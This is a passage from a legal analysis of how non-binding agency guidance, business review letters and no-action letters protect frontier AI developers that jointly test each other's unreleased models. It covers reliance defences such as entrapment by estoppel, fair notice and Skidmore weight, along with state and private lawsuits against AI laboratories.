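Later work puts more weight on how uncertainty harms the company itself. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, point out that a company already doing the right thing gains little by adjusting its conduct slightly, but loses directly when a regulator becomes more likely to disapprove. They think this explains why large, well-advised corporations sometimes accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, a law-review article, concludes that lower uncertainty tends to produce both more compliance and larger private gains.

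Deterred projects are hard to document because projects that never happen leave little record. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE, 2026) made this point in comments to the Justice Department and the FTC, arguing that the harm from withdrawing the 2000 guidelines lies mainly in collaborations that companies narrow, delay or abandon. One of its examples is a report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information to detect "adversarial distillation", the use of a model's outputs to copy its abilities, but were unsure how much antitrust law allowed them to share. ICLE was arguing for new safe harbours, so it had reason to stress legal uncertainty as the explanation for limited sharing. Companies also keep secrets from rivals for ordinary commercial reasons, which a safe harbour would not change.

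### Why companies follow guidance that does not bind them

In the example so far, guidance has been a promise not to sue. But in much guidance, an agency asks companies to do something, and they may in principle ignore the request. Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, wanted to know how often companies feel able to ignore such requests.

Between September 2016 and July 2017, Parrillo interviewed 135 people who dealt with guidance in eight areas of federal regulation, including drugs, banking, the environment and workplace safety, but not AI. About a quarter were serving agency officials and almost half worked in industry. Most of the rest came from advocacy groups and unions. Of the 100 interviewees outside the agencies, 58 had previously worked at one. Parrillo found interviewees by asking each one to name others who knew the subject. This is a good way to find informed people, but it cannot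 show how common their views are.

Parrillo found that companies often have little practical choice but to follow guidance, mostly because of how Congress designed the regulatory system. The pressure is strongest when a company needs an agency's permission. A drug company may spend $100 million on a study before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether to approve the drug. A former FDA official told him that companies would not depart from guidance without a "gold-plated assurance" that the agency would accept their alternative.

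Banks follow guidance for a slightly different reason, which is that they want examiners to believe their mistakes were honest. Examiners visit regularly, and the rules are so complicated that every bank breaks some. One former Federal Reserve official advised banks never to tell an examiner that something was "only guidance". A former industry consultant thought a bank would not antagonise its regulator over a line of business worth $10 million or $20 million, but might over one worth $100 million.

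Companies also follow guidance because of their own staff. Many compliance officers are not lawyers, and they put an agency's bulletin on their checklist without asking whether it is binding. Finally, a company may fear an enforcement case, especially if losing could shut it out of its industry. Hospitals, for example, fear exclusion from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, because it can close them. Only four interviewees mentioned judges' respect for an agency's reading of the law as a reason to follow guidance.

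Where these pressures are weak, companies often ignore guidance. The federal workplace-safety agency has so few inspectors that it would need about a century to visit every employer once. A former regional official at the agency said that average manufacturers and construction companies followed its guidance "not at all".

The pressure to follow guidance was also weak in the FTC's consumer-protection work. The agency does not approve products in advance or inspect companies routinely, and without a specific rule it has to prove each violation separately. David Vladeck, who once ran that part of the agency, told Parrillo that guidance could not push reputable companies much beyond what their industry already accepted.

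Frontier developers do not fit neatly into either group. They need no federal licence to release a model in the United States, so FTC guidance recommending more testing than the industry already does would probably have a limited effect. They do need licences for some exports, and guidance from the office that grants those licences should have more effect. They also have compliance staff and, through voluntary testing, a continuing relationship with the Commerce Department.

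Companies need no such pressure to use guidance that permits something they already want to do, as long as they trust the agency to keep its word. Parrillo found that agencies' assurances were often much stronger in practice than in law. A 1998 study he cites found that the SEC appeared never to have proceeded against anyone who relied in good faith on a no-action letter. A lawyer at a Fortune 100 company thought that following Environmental Protection Agency guidance protected a company "98%" of the time. Both support the idea that a letter sharply reduces the risk on the issuer's line of the table but does not eliminate it.

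### How guidance can raise the risk

Guidance can raise a company's legal risk even if the company never asked for it. Once an agency has described what a careful company does, departing from that description looks worse. A lawyer in a large health-care practice told Parrillo that failing to follow guidance was a "bad fact" when prosecutors were trying to prove criminal intent. A plaintiff in a negligence suit can also offer guidance as evidence of what reasonable care required.

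In the formula, departing from guidance changes the loss from a case as well as the chance of one. In the earlier example, a private suit costs $30 million to defend and could lead to a $900 million award. If departing from guidance raises the plaintiffs' chance of winning from 30 to 40 percent, the average loss, including defense costs, rises from $300 million to $390 million. The Justice Department's December memorandum could have a similar effect, because a developer that cannot reconstruct what its agents did will now find it harder to argue that nobody expected it to be able to.

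Agency enforcement based on guidance can also lead to private lawsuits. Consumers have sued food companies on the basis of FDA warning letters, some of which rested on the companies' failure to follow guidance. A former senior FDA lawyer told Parrillo that large companies could handle such suits but small ones suffered. Guidance written with the largest laboratories in mind might likewise set a standard that a small AI developer cannot afford to meet.

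Asking for guidance creates other risks. In the last column of the table, the public file on A and B's request raises the chance of a private suit from 3 percent to 8 percent, and the expected legal cost rises to $29 million. Together with the $1 million application cost, that cancels the whole gain from the letter, even though the Justice Department keeps its word.

That assumption is pessimistic, but it could be right. The subscribers who sued in September based their case on an exchange of public statements, and a public file about rivals testing each other's unreleased models would give lawyers far more detail. But the file would also contain the government's reasons for thinking the plan harmless, which a judge would probably take into account. Publicity could therefore raise or lower the number, and A and B would have to estimate its effect themselves before applying.

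They would also have to consider that they might get an unfavorable answer, or none. A refusal can mean that officials see a problem, and by then the Division has the documents. Silence is harder to interpret because it may only reflect the staff shortage that Morrison Foerster describes.

The risk of refusal matters less for a project that a company would otherwise abandon. A and B would drop their $30 million test without a letter, so if the Division refuses, they lose only the $1 million application cost. If we ignore publicity, a favourable letter would leave them $16 million better off before subtracting that cost, so applying is worthwhile if the chance of success is better than one in sixteen.

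The calculation changes if the test is worth $50 million. A and B would then go ahead without a letter and expect to gain $14 million. If a refusal would raise the chance of a Justice Department case to 15 percent, forcing them to abandon the test, applying makes sense only if they think their chance of a favourable letter is at least 42 percent. A company with a valuable but slightly doubtful project may therefore reasonably choose not to ask, and the agency may never hear about some of the plans it would most like to examine.

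Delay also makes a test of an unreleased model less valuable, because the test is most useful before release. If waiting halved the value of A and B's $30 million test, the remaining $15 million would only just cover the expected legal cost and the application.

With a general policy statement, A and B would not have to apply for a letter, but they would have less protection. If a statement on safety testing lowered the chance of a Justice Department case from 5 percent to 2 percent and left the other figures unchanged, the expected legal cost would be $24 million, and A and B would gain $6 million from the test. That is less than half of what they could gain with a favourable letter, but they could start the test the same day.

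## Whether guidance binds agencies and prosecutors

A and B calculated that a favourable letter cut the chance of a Justice Department case from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. The remaining 0.5 percent is the chance that the department changes its mind. If it did, A and B would want a court to hold the department to its letter. They would start from a weak position, because guidance generally does not bind the agency that issued it.

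According to the Department of Justice's *Introduction* to the Justice Manual, its published handbook of internal policy, nobody may rely on the manual to create rights "enforceable at law by any party in any matter, civil or criminal". The manual's chapter *Limitations on Issuance and Use of Guidance Documents*, which the department updated in September 2026, extends the disclaimer to guidance written for the public. Offices that issue such guidance must state that it does not bind outsiders and that the department may withdraw or change it in its "complete discretion". This requirement may not apply to the December memorandum on AI compliance, because the chapter's definition of guidance leaves out documents about enforcement priorities and the factors prosecutors weigh.

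The same chapter bars Department lawyers from suing a company merely for ignoring guidance. They must prove that it broke a statute or regulation, although they may use its awareness of the guidance as evidence that it knew the law. But these limits are part of the Justice Manual, so the disclaimer in the introduction would be an obstacle for a company that tried to enforce them in court.

The Justice Department's regulation on business review letters, 28 CFR 50.6, leaves the Antitrust Division "completely free" to sue later. If the Division receives a company's documents and does not act, it may still act later. The letters also cover only the antitrust laws. The Division quoted the "completely free" wording in August 2026, in *Justice Department Withdraws Business Review Letter Issued to Proxy Advisory Firm*.

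### Why courts leave the choice of cases alone

Judges rarely second-guess an agency's decision not to bring a case. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas asked the FDA to stop the states from using drugs it had never approved for executions. The FDA refused. A federal appeals court found that refusal irrational, relying partly on a policy statement in which the FDA had described itself as "obligated" to investigate some unapproved uses of drugs.

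All nine justices voted to reverse, and eight joined an opinion that presumes courts cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. An agency has to decide whether a violation is worth its limited staff and whether it is likely to win, and it knows more about both than a judge does. An agency that refuses to act also does not use its coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. The majority compared the refusal to a prosecutor's choice not to indict.

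The policy statement did not help the prisoners because it was vague, concerned doctors' use of drugs, and accompanied a proposed rule that the FDA never adopted. The Supreme Court left open whether a properly adopted agency rule might give judges a standard to apply.

Congress can remove the presumption by telling an agency when it must act. In one labour statute, for example, it provided that the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over certain union elections. The majority also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its duties, or when a case involves constitutional rights. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption was contrary to the rule of law. He would have let courts review refusals to act while giving the agency plenty of latitude.

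The presumption helps A and B while the Division keeps its word, because a rival developer or a consumer group could not get a judge to order the Division to sue them. It does not help them if the Division sues. Courts rarely dismiss a case because prosecutors chose their target unwisely or treated someone else more gently, though they will step in if the choice rested on a forbidden ground such as race or religion. Otherwise the defendant has to win on a recognised legal defence, and a company with a favourable letter has several to consider.

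### Entrapment by estoppel

The most promising defence in a criminal case is entrapment by estoppel, the due-process rule against convicting people for conduct that a responsible official told them was lawful. The defence does not require that the official intended to trap anyone.

The rule comes from the Supreme Court's *Raley v. State of Ohio* (1959). Four people refused to answer questions from Ohio's Un-American Activities Commission, claiming the privilege against self-incrimination. The chairman told three of them that they could claim it and helped the fourth phrase the claim. But an Ohio immunity statute had taken the privilege away, and Ohio convicted all four on the theory that everyone is presumed to know the law. The justices divided equally over one conviction and reversed the rest, calling the prosecutions "an indefensible sort of entrapment by the State".

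Six years later, in *Cox v. Louisiana* (1965), the Supreme Court extended the rule to permission from the police. A civil-rights leader had led about 2,000 demonstrators to a pavement 101 feet from the courthouse steps in Baton Rouge, and the police chief had told him to keep to that side of the street. Louisiana convicted him of picketing "near" a courthouse and gave him the maximum sentence, a year in jail and a $5,000 fine. The chief testified that he had not meant to grant permission, but he had never told anyone so, and the Court gave his private intention no weight.

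Justice Black dissented because, in his view, a police chief cannot authorise people to break state law. The majority answered that the officers had interpreted a vague word, which is different from a "waiver of law". They could tell demonstrators how far away counts as "near", but they could not have given permission for a robbery. The Sherman Act raises many similar questions of interpretation. Whether an exchange of test results restrains trade unreasonably is a matter of degree, and an official who answers that question is interpreting the statute, whereas an official who told two developers that they could fix their prices would be waiving it.

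Unlike Cox and the Ohio witnesses, who had dealt with officials face to face, the company in United States v. Pennsylvania Industrial Chemical Corp. (1973) had only published regulations to rely on. It had discharged industrial waste into the Monongahela River without a permit, and a court fined it the maximum of $2,500 on each of four counts. The Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899 prohibited dumping "any refuse matter", but the Army Corps of Engineers, which administered the Act, had long read it to cover only waste that obstructed navigation. The Supreme Court rejected this reading and held that the Act covered the company's waste, but ruled that the company should have been allowed to prove that the regulations misled it.

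The justices left the trial court to decide whether the company had really relied on the regulations and whether such reliance would have been reasonable. The government had a good argument that it would not, because the Court had already read the Act broadly in a 1966 case. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist thought that case settled the matter. A company that keeps following agency guidance after a court has contradicted it therefore takes a considerable risk.

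The elements of the defence vary a little between courts. The Ninth Circuit's *Entrapment by Estoppel Defense* is a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court that covers California and other western states. Under it, a defendant must prove five things, each of them more likely true than not:

1. The official had the power to give the advice.
2. The official knew all the relevant historical facts.
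3. The official affirmatively told the defendant that the conduct was permissible.
4. The defendant relied on what the official said.
5. The reliance was reasonable, meaning that someone who sincerely wanted to obey the law would have accepted the advice without asking further.

Defendants who say an official approved their conduct often lose over whether the official knew all the relevant facts. In the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Polzin* (2026), a man was convicted under the federal conflict-of-interest statute after sending vehicles to a repair shop that his wife owned. He testified that his supervisor knew about the shop and had approved. The supervisor denied it, and a former employee of the shop said the defendant used to hide when immigration agents brought their vehicles in. The court thought the defendant would have had little reason to hide if he believed he had approval, and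 it upheld the conviction. The decision is unpublished and does not bind later courts, but it shows how closely judges check a claim that an official knew everything.

An official's answer must also be clear. In an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a federal official told a marijuana dispensary operator that it was up to cities and counties to decide how to handle the matter. The court found that statement too vague to count as permission.

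In *United States v. Ahmadou* (2025), the Fifth Circuit doubted that an implied assurance is enough for a defense. A student from Niger had rented guns at a Texas shooting range, which federal law forbids for most holders of student visas. The range's form listed people who may not possess firearms but left out visa holders, and the judges thought this probably only implied that he was eligible. They acknowledged that their doubt was in tension with *Cox*, where the Supreme Court had accepted assurances "either express or implied", and they decided the case on another ground.

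The appeals court reasoned that a licensed gun dealer is a private business and cannot speak for the government. Four other appeals courts agree, and only the Ninth Circuit disagrees. An assurance from an independent safety auditor would therefore probably not support the defence for a frontier developer, even if the auditor held a government licence. The government's own model testers at the Commerce Department are federal officials, but they have no authority to say what antitrust law permits.

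Courts are less settled on whether a defendant can rely on an official who has high rank but no authority over the law in question. A related defence, public authority, covers people who say an official authorised them to do something otherwise illegal. Emmerich (2025), in *The President Told Me To*, describes how defendants charged over the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021 argued that they had acted on President Trump's word. They relied on a Watergate-era decision, United States v. Barker, in which the judges split over whether the official must actually have had the authority to permit the conduct. A developer would face the same uncertainty if the White House encouraged it to cooperate with a rival, and a letter from the Antitrust Division would be much safer to rely on.

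### Fair notice

Entrapment by estoppel requires an official to have said something reassuring. The fair-notice principle, which comes from due process, requires the government to give people a reasonable chance to know what the law forbids before it punishes them. It can help a company when the agency said nothing, or said something different later.

Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham (2012) was a dispute over overtime pay. For decades, drug companies had treated the representatives who visit doctors as "outside salesmen", who are not entitled to overtime, and the Department of Labor had never objected. From 2009, the department argued in briefs filed in private lawsuits that the representatives were entitled to overtime. Courts at that time usually accepted an agency's reading of its own regulations, but the Supreme Court refused to in this case, by five votes to four, because accepting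 it would have imposed potentially massive liability for years in which no company could have known the department's view.

After setting the department's reading aside, the majority interpreted the law for itself and concluded that the representatives were exempt. If it had read the law the other way, the company could still have owed its employees back pay, despite the lack of fair notice.

The principle is stronger when the government itself is punishing someone. Three days after *Christopher*, in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations*, the Court reviewed the broadcasting regulator's findings that two networks had aired indecent material. The regulator had judged the programmes under a stricter policy on brief expletives and nudity that it adopted after they were broadcast. All eight justices who took part voted to set the findings aside.

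Fair notice only protects past conduct, though. Once an agency announces its new reading, companies have notice and can be punished for what they do afterwards. If an agency withdrew a favourable policy on safety testing, it could therefore penalise tests run after the withdrawal but not those run before it.

### An agency's own rules

An agency must follow its own regulations while they remain in force, even if it had no obligation to adopt them. Lawyers call this the *Accardi* principle, after an immigrant who had asked the government to suspend his deportation. The regulations required the Board of Immigration Appeals to decide such requests using its own judgment. He alleged that before the Board ruled, the Attorney General had circulated a confidential list of "unsavory characters" that included Accardi's name. In 1954 the Supreme Court held that the Attorney General would have violated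 his own regulations if he had dictated the Board's decision, and that Accardi was entitled to a hearing to prove the allegation. He lost at that hearing, and the Court upheld the result the next year.

In United States v. Caceres (1979), the Court limited the principle that agencies must follow their own rules. An Internal Revenue Service agent had secretly recorded a taxpayer offering him bribes, without properly obtaining the advance approval that the agency's manual required. The Court refused to exclude the recordings from the taxpayer's trial, because neither the Constitution nor any statute required the approval, and because the taxpayer could not claim to have relied on the manual when he offered the bribes. The Court also worried that if courts excluded evidence after every breach of an internal rule, agencies would write fewer rules to restrain themselves.

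That concern helps explain why the Justice Manual has its disclaimer. It also suggests an argument for companies, since a developer that had arranged its testing around a published policy would, unlike the bribe-giver, have relied on that policy. But judges have generally refused to let defendants enforce the manual. The best-known example is the department's policy against retrying someone in federal court for conduct that a state has already prosecuted. Defendants have often invoked this policy, and the appeals courts have consistently treated it as a matter for the department.

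How much the *Accardi* principle protects a company depends on what the agency's regulation says. In its published rules of practice, the FTC promises not to proceed against a company that relied in good faith on the Commission's advice, so a court could probably hold it to that promise. The Antitrust Division's procedure is also in a regulation, but that regulation lets the Division change its position, so it could sue A and B after sending them a favourable letter without breaking its own rules.

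### Estoppel in civil cases

In private disputes, courts may bar a person from going back on a statement if someone else reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. Courts almost never apply this rule, called estoppel, to the government.

In Heckler v. Community Health Services (1984), a non-profit home-care provider asked the insurance company that handled its Medicare claims whether it could keep certain federal grants without reducing its claims. The insurer said several times that it could. That was wrong, and the government demanded the overpayment back. The Supreme Court held that the provider had to repay it, because the provider had lost only money it was never entitled to and should have obtained a written answer from the government instead of relying on a contractor's oral advice.

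A retired Navy welder had a more sympathetic case in OPM v. Richmond (1990). He had asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and they told him an outdated rule. He followed it and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Court ruled against him because the Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury that Congress has not authorised, and a mistaken official cannot authorise them. It noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

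Neither decision completely rules out estoppel. A developer defending itself against an antitrust suit would not be claiming money from the Treasury, so the constitutional objection in *Richmond* would not apply. But lower courts usually also require "affirmative misconduct", something worse than an honest mistake. Changing a policy after warning that it might change is unlikely to meet that standard.

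### Reliance defences that Congress has enacted

Congress has sometimes passed laws protecting people who rely on agency guidance. In 1947, after a Supreme Court ruling exposed employers to many claims for unpaid working time, it gave them a defence for acting in good faith on the written views of the government's wage administrator. Similar defences exist in securities and consumer-credit law. Unlike a promise from an enforcement agency, these defences bind courts and private plaintiffs, and they generally still protect past conduct if the agency later withdraws its statement or a court rejects it.

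They differ in the statements a company may rely on.

| Law | What a company may rely on | Are staff letters covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Securities Act of 1933, section 19(a) | A rule or regulation of the SEC | No |
| Securities Exchange Act of 1934, section 23(a) | A rule, regulation or order of the SEC | No |
| Minimum wage and overtime law (Portal-to-Portal Act, section 10) | A written regulation, order, ruling, approval or interpretation of the Wage and Hour Administrator, or the agency's enforcement policy towards that class of employer | Only letters from the Administrator |
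| Truth in Lending Act, section 130(f) | A rule, regulation or interpretation of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or an interpretation or approval by an employee authorised to give it | Yes, if the employee had that authority |
| Sherman Act and section 5 of the FTC Act | No general defence of this kind | No |

The securities defence in section 19(a) does not protect a company that relies on an SEC no-action letter, because the letter comes from the staff rather than the Commission. A company sued by its shareholders can still show the letter to the court as evidence that it acted in good faith, which matters under the fraud rules because they require proof of intent or recklessness.

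The credit statute lets an agency offer protection much closer to immunity. In 2019 the consumer finance bureau began offering companies formal approvals under the Truth in Lending Act and two similar statutes, including the lending-discrimination law that worried Upstart. A lender with such an approval would have had a defence if its borrowers sued, whereas Upstart's no-action letter covered only action by the bureau. The bureau could offer these approvals only because Congress had written the defence into law, and the FTC and the Antitrust Division could not create one themselves.

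### Whose promise is it?

A promise from one office may not bind another, even inside the Justice Department. The department has 93 US attorneys, and the appeals courts disagree about whether a written deal with one of them protects a defendant from the others. Ghislaine Maxwell argued that a 2007 agreement between Jeffrey Epstein and federal prosecutors in Florida, which covered his accomplices, barred her prosecution in New York. In 2024 the federal appeals court there ruled that the agreement bound only the Florida office, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Some other appeals courts presume that a promise in the name of "the government" binds every federal prosecutor unless its terms are narrower.

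A business review letter avoids most of this difficulty. *General functions* (2014), a provision in the Code of Federal Regulations, puts the head of the Antitrust Division in charge of enforcing the federal antitrust laws, in both civil and criminal cases. A US attorney in San Francisco could not simply bring a Sherman Act case over A and B's joint test while the Division's letter stood, but could charge a company under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which the letter does not cover.

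A prosecutor's promise not to bring charges may bind a successor in the same office. In 2021 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court overturned Bill Cosby's conviction for sexual assault because an earlier district attorney had announced that he would not prosecute. Cosby had then testified in a civil suit without invoking his right to silence, and a later district attorney used the testimony against him. Federal courts need not follow that decision, and the court treated the announcement as an unconditional promise, which the Antitrust Division's letters are worded to avoid making.

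Other federal agencies have even more freedom. A Justice Department letter does not stop the FTC from challenging most Sherman Act violations as unfair methods of competition under section 5. In practice the two agencies divide cases between them, so a second federal investigation of the same plan is unlikely, but it would become more likely if their leaders came into conflict over AI policy.

State attorneys general have the most freedom to depart from federal guidance. In 1988 the FTC approved a merger of two supermarket chains, American Stores and Lucky, on conditions that it had negotiated. California sued to block the merger the next day. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that a court could order the company to sell off stores at the state's request, even though the FTC had approved the merger. State assurances do not protect against federal charges either. Under the Ninth Circuit's jury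 instruction, someone charged with a federal crime cannot rely on advice from a state or local official, so approval from California's attorney general would not give a frontier developer a defence to a federal charge.

### If the Division changed its mind

Suppose the Division gives A and B a favourable letter, and they run six joint tests over the next year. A new head of the Division then decides that rivals should not see each other's unreleased models, withdraws the letter and considers what to do about the six tests.

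A criminal charge over the past tests would probably fail, mainly because of entrapment by estoppel. The Division is the office responsible for antitrust enforcement, and if A and B made full disclosure, it knew the relevant facts. Reliance would be easy to prove because A and B asked before starting and then did what they had described.

The difficulty is the third element, which would require A and B to show that the Division told them the tests were permissible. Its letter would state only that it had no present intention to challenge them. A strict judge might conclude that nobody told A and B the tests were lawful. But a company would naturally take several pages of reasoning like that in the universities' letter as an assurance. Courts have not had to settle the point because, by its own account, the Division has never brought such a prosecution.

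A and B could also argue that they did not intend to restrain trade. In United States v. United States Gypsum (1978), a case about manufacturers who phoned one another to check prices, the Supreme Court held that a criminal antitrust conviction requires proof of intent. The Court was partly concerned that fear of prosecution would discourage companies from useful exchanges close to the legal line. Jurors would find it hard to believe that two companies meant to restrain trade when they had sent their plan to the government and waited months for an answer.

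Fair notice would give this defence a little support, because the Division would be punishing conduct it had recently decided to tolerate. Neither the *Accardi* principle nor any statutory reliance defence would help.

In a civil suit to stop future tests, however, A and B would have no promise about the future to enforce, and civil estoppel would almost certainly fail because the letter had warned them. They could still win by persuading the court that joint testing does more good than harm to competition. If they lost, they would have to stop the tests and pay their own lawyers, but the Division cannot collect civil fines under the Sherman Act and can recover damages only when the government itself has suffered a loss.

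The letter therefore reduces both the probability of a loss and its likely size. The earlier table used a $400 million loss from a Justice Department case in every column. If removing the criminal risk cut that loss to $100 million, the expected cost of a department case in the favourable column would fall from $2 million to $0.5 million, a small change in a total expected cost of $14 million.

All of this depends on A and B keeping to the plan they described. If a bad test result led their safety teams to start comparing launch dates by phone, the Division could say it never knew about those calls. The defence would then fail for the same reason it did for the man with the repair shop.

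## What guidance counts for in court

Suppose the Justice Department keeps its word to A and B, but a group of A's customers sues both companies, claiming that the joint test is an illegal agreement between rivals. Estoppel and fair notice don't help A and B here, because those defenses work against the government and the customers made no promise. A and B can still show the judge the Antitrust Division's letter and argue that its reasoning is right.

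### Skidmore weight

In Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), a dispute between private parties, the Supreme Court explained how much weight courts should give non-binding agency guidance. Seven employees of a meat-packing plant in Fort Worth, Texas, had agreed to spend three or four nights a week on the premises in case of fire. Alarms were rare, and the company's fire hall had beds, a radio and a pool table. The men sued for overtime pay for those nights, and the lower courts ruled that waiting for an alarm could not count as work.

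In Skidmore v. Swift & Co. (1944), the Supreme Court considered the views of the head of the Labor Department's wage and hour division, who had published a bulletin about waiting time. His brief suggested leaving out the hours the employees spent sleeping and eating, and counting the rest as working time. The Court sent the case back for a fresh decision and explained how to use his view. That view did not bind any court, but he had seen far more of these disputes than any judge. Its weight would depend on "the thoroughness evident in its consideration, the validity of its reasoning", and its consistency with the agency's earlier and later statements. Lawyers now call this Skidmore weight.

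A judge would probably read A and B's letter with some respect if the Division had spent months on the file and written several pages of analysis, as it did for the fifteen universities. Consistency would be harder to show, because the Division withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024. A bigger weakness is that the Division worked largely from the companies' own account of their plan, whereas the customers' lawyers can demand internal emails and question engineers under oath. The letter also describes what the Division intends to do, so the judge would have to infer how the Division reads the Sherman Act.

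In the earlier example, private plaintiffs had a 30 percent chance of winning, and their suit cost A and B $300 million on average. If a persuasive letter cut that chance to 20 percent, the average loss would fall to $210 million. With a 3 percent chance of a private suit, that would save A and B $2.7 million on average. This is far less than the $18 million the letter saves them by making a Justice Department case less likely.

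### Loper Bright and Kisor

For forty years, courts gave some agency interpretations much more weight than they do now. Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if the judge would have read it differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, a federal agency had required some herring boats to carry observers and pay for them, at up to $710 a day, under a statute that did not mention such a charge for herring boats.

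The majority relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". An agency's reading "cannot bind a court", but judges may still learn from it. The majority quoted the *Skidmore* test with approval and added that a reading is especially useful if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the statute and has kept to it, or if it rests on facts within the agency's expertise.

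The overruling of *Chevron* changed little for informal guidance, which had seldom received *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court had already held in 2000 and 2001 that opinion letters and similar documents normally earn only *Skidmore* weight. *After Chevron* (Bamberger, Boccuzzi and Baldwin, 2024) also warns against overstating the decision's significance. The decision had a larger effect on formal regulations that interpret a statute, which now have to persuade the judge too, unless Congress gave the agency power to settle the point.

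The majority's remarks about interpretations issued soon after a statute passes and kept consistent over time give the Antitrust Division little support, because the Sherman Act dates from 1890 and any official view on rivals testing each other's AI models would be new. But the Division knows a great deal about how markets work, so a judge might give more weight to its finding that shared test results are unlikely to reveal prices or launch plans than to its opinion on what the statute means.

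Courts use a different rule when an agency interprets its own regulation. In Kisor v. Wilkie (2019), a Vietnam veteran sought disability pay for post-traumatic stress. The Department of Veterans Affairs refused in 1983. When he asked again in 2006, it agreed to pay only from the date of the new request, because of how it understood the word "relevant" in one of its regulations. The Supreme Court kept the old rule that judges should accept an agency's reading of its own regulation, but set strict limits. The judge must first use every ordinary method of interpretation and still find the regulation genuinely ambiguous. The reading must then be reasonable and reflect the agency's official position, expertise and considered judgment. Judges should not defer to an argument the agency came up with for a lawsuit, or to a new reading that takes people by surprise. When the case went back, the appeals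 court found that "relevant" had only one reasonable meaning and ruled against the veteran without deferring to the department.

*Loper Bright* did not overrule *Kisor*, so courts can still give informal guidance more than *Skidmore* weight when it explains a regulation. That could matter for export controls, where the Commerce Department interprets its own long, technical rules. It would rarely matter for the Sherman Act, because the Antitrust Division has not issued regulations on what counts as an unreasonable restraint of trade.

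### How judges have treated no-action letters

Judges have sometimes given SEC staff letters more authority than these rules justify. Nagy (1998), in *Judicial Reliance on Regulatory Interpretations in SEC No-Action Letters*, found that many courts accepted the letters as definitive without analysing the statute or rule themselves. Nagy argued that the letters did not warrant this treatment and proposed a framework for examining them before deferring to them. Truth on the Market's *Legal Status of the SEC's Manual of Publicly Available Telephone Interpretations* (2006) reported that courts still frequently deferred to the letters, although the SEC says they are not official expressions of its views.

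Several courts looked more closely at the legal effect of guidance in cases about an SEC staff letter to the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel. In 1991 the company adopted a policy against employing gay people and dismissed several workers. New York City's pension fund, a shareholder, asked for a vote on a non-discrimination policy. In the 1992 letter, SEC staff told the company it could leave the proposal off the ballot. They said companies could generally exclude proposals about their ordinary employees, even if the proposals raised important social questions. The Commission endorsed the staff's position.

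In 1993 a union successfully sued to put a similar proposal before Wal-Mart's shareholders. The judge refused to follow the Cracker Barrel letter because it conflicted with a position the Commission had adopted in 1976 after public comment. The pension funds meanwhile sued the SEC, and in *New York City Emp. Retirement System v. SEC* (1994) a judge in the Southern District of New York agreed that the SEC had made a legislative rule without the required notice and comment.

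The Second Circuit Court of Appeals reversed that ruling the next year in *New York City Employees' Ret. Sys. v. Sec. & Exch. Comm'n* (1995). It reasoned that a no-action letter does not "impose or fix a legal relationship" for anyone involved. The SEC did not need to seek public comment, because the letter did not decide anyone's rights, and the funds could still sue Cracker Barrel directly. Under this reasoning, an agency can issue letters easily, but a letter does not protect the company that holds it from shareholder lawsuits.

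Later courts have mostly treated SEC staff letters as one argument to weigh among others. A New York trial judge wrote in 1997 that the letters deserve deference as interpretations, but in Gryl v. Shire Pharmaceuticals (2002), the Second Circuit treated them as persuasive at most. A shareholder in that case relied on a staff letter about how a board must approve certain share transactions, but the court interpreted the SEC's rule itself and ruled for the defendants.

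In Trinity Wall Street v. Wal-Mart (2015), a New York church wanted shareholders to vote on how the board oversees sales of products such as rifles with high-capacity magazines. SEC staff told Wal-Mart that they would not object if it left the proposal out. The church sued and won in the trial court. The Third Circuit reversed based on its own analysis, describing the staff's letter as informal and not binding. The staff then announced that they disagreed with part of the court's reasoning, though the court had reached the result their letter supported.

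### Suits that no federal letter can stop

Wal-Mart had a favourable letter and still needed an appeal to win. A and B would be in the same position if their customers sued, with more at stake. The Clayton Act, the 1914 statute that supplements the Sherman Act, gives private plaintiffs their right to triple damages. It also lets them use a final judgment that the government won in a contested federal case as initial proof of the violation. Congress gave defendants no matching benefit when the government decides not to sue. The Mondaq article on safety collaboration suggests that courts could treat federal guidance as persuasive in private and state cases, but warns that aggressive private litigants may still sue companies for cooperating on safety.

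State attorneys general can sue for triple damages under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, and they can also sue under their own state's antitrust and consumer laws. Some of these state laws give federal views a formal role. Florida's consumer-protection statute requires courts to give "due consideration and great weight" to the FTC's interpretations of section 5, so an FTC statement on safety advertising could carry more weight in Florida than it would under *Skidmore*. The FTC still could not withdraw a case brought by the state.

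The states now want limits on OpenAI's model development as well as money. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, Florida asked a court in September 2026 to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. The eight states that sued in October want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values.

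On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco, seeking an even broader order. Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI want an immediate ban on developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's best current model, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). No prosecutor or regulator is involved in the case.

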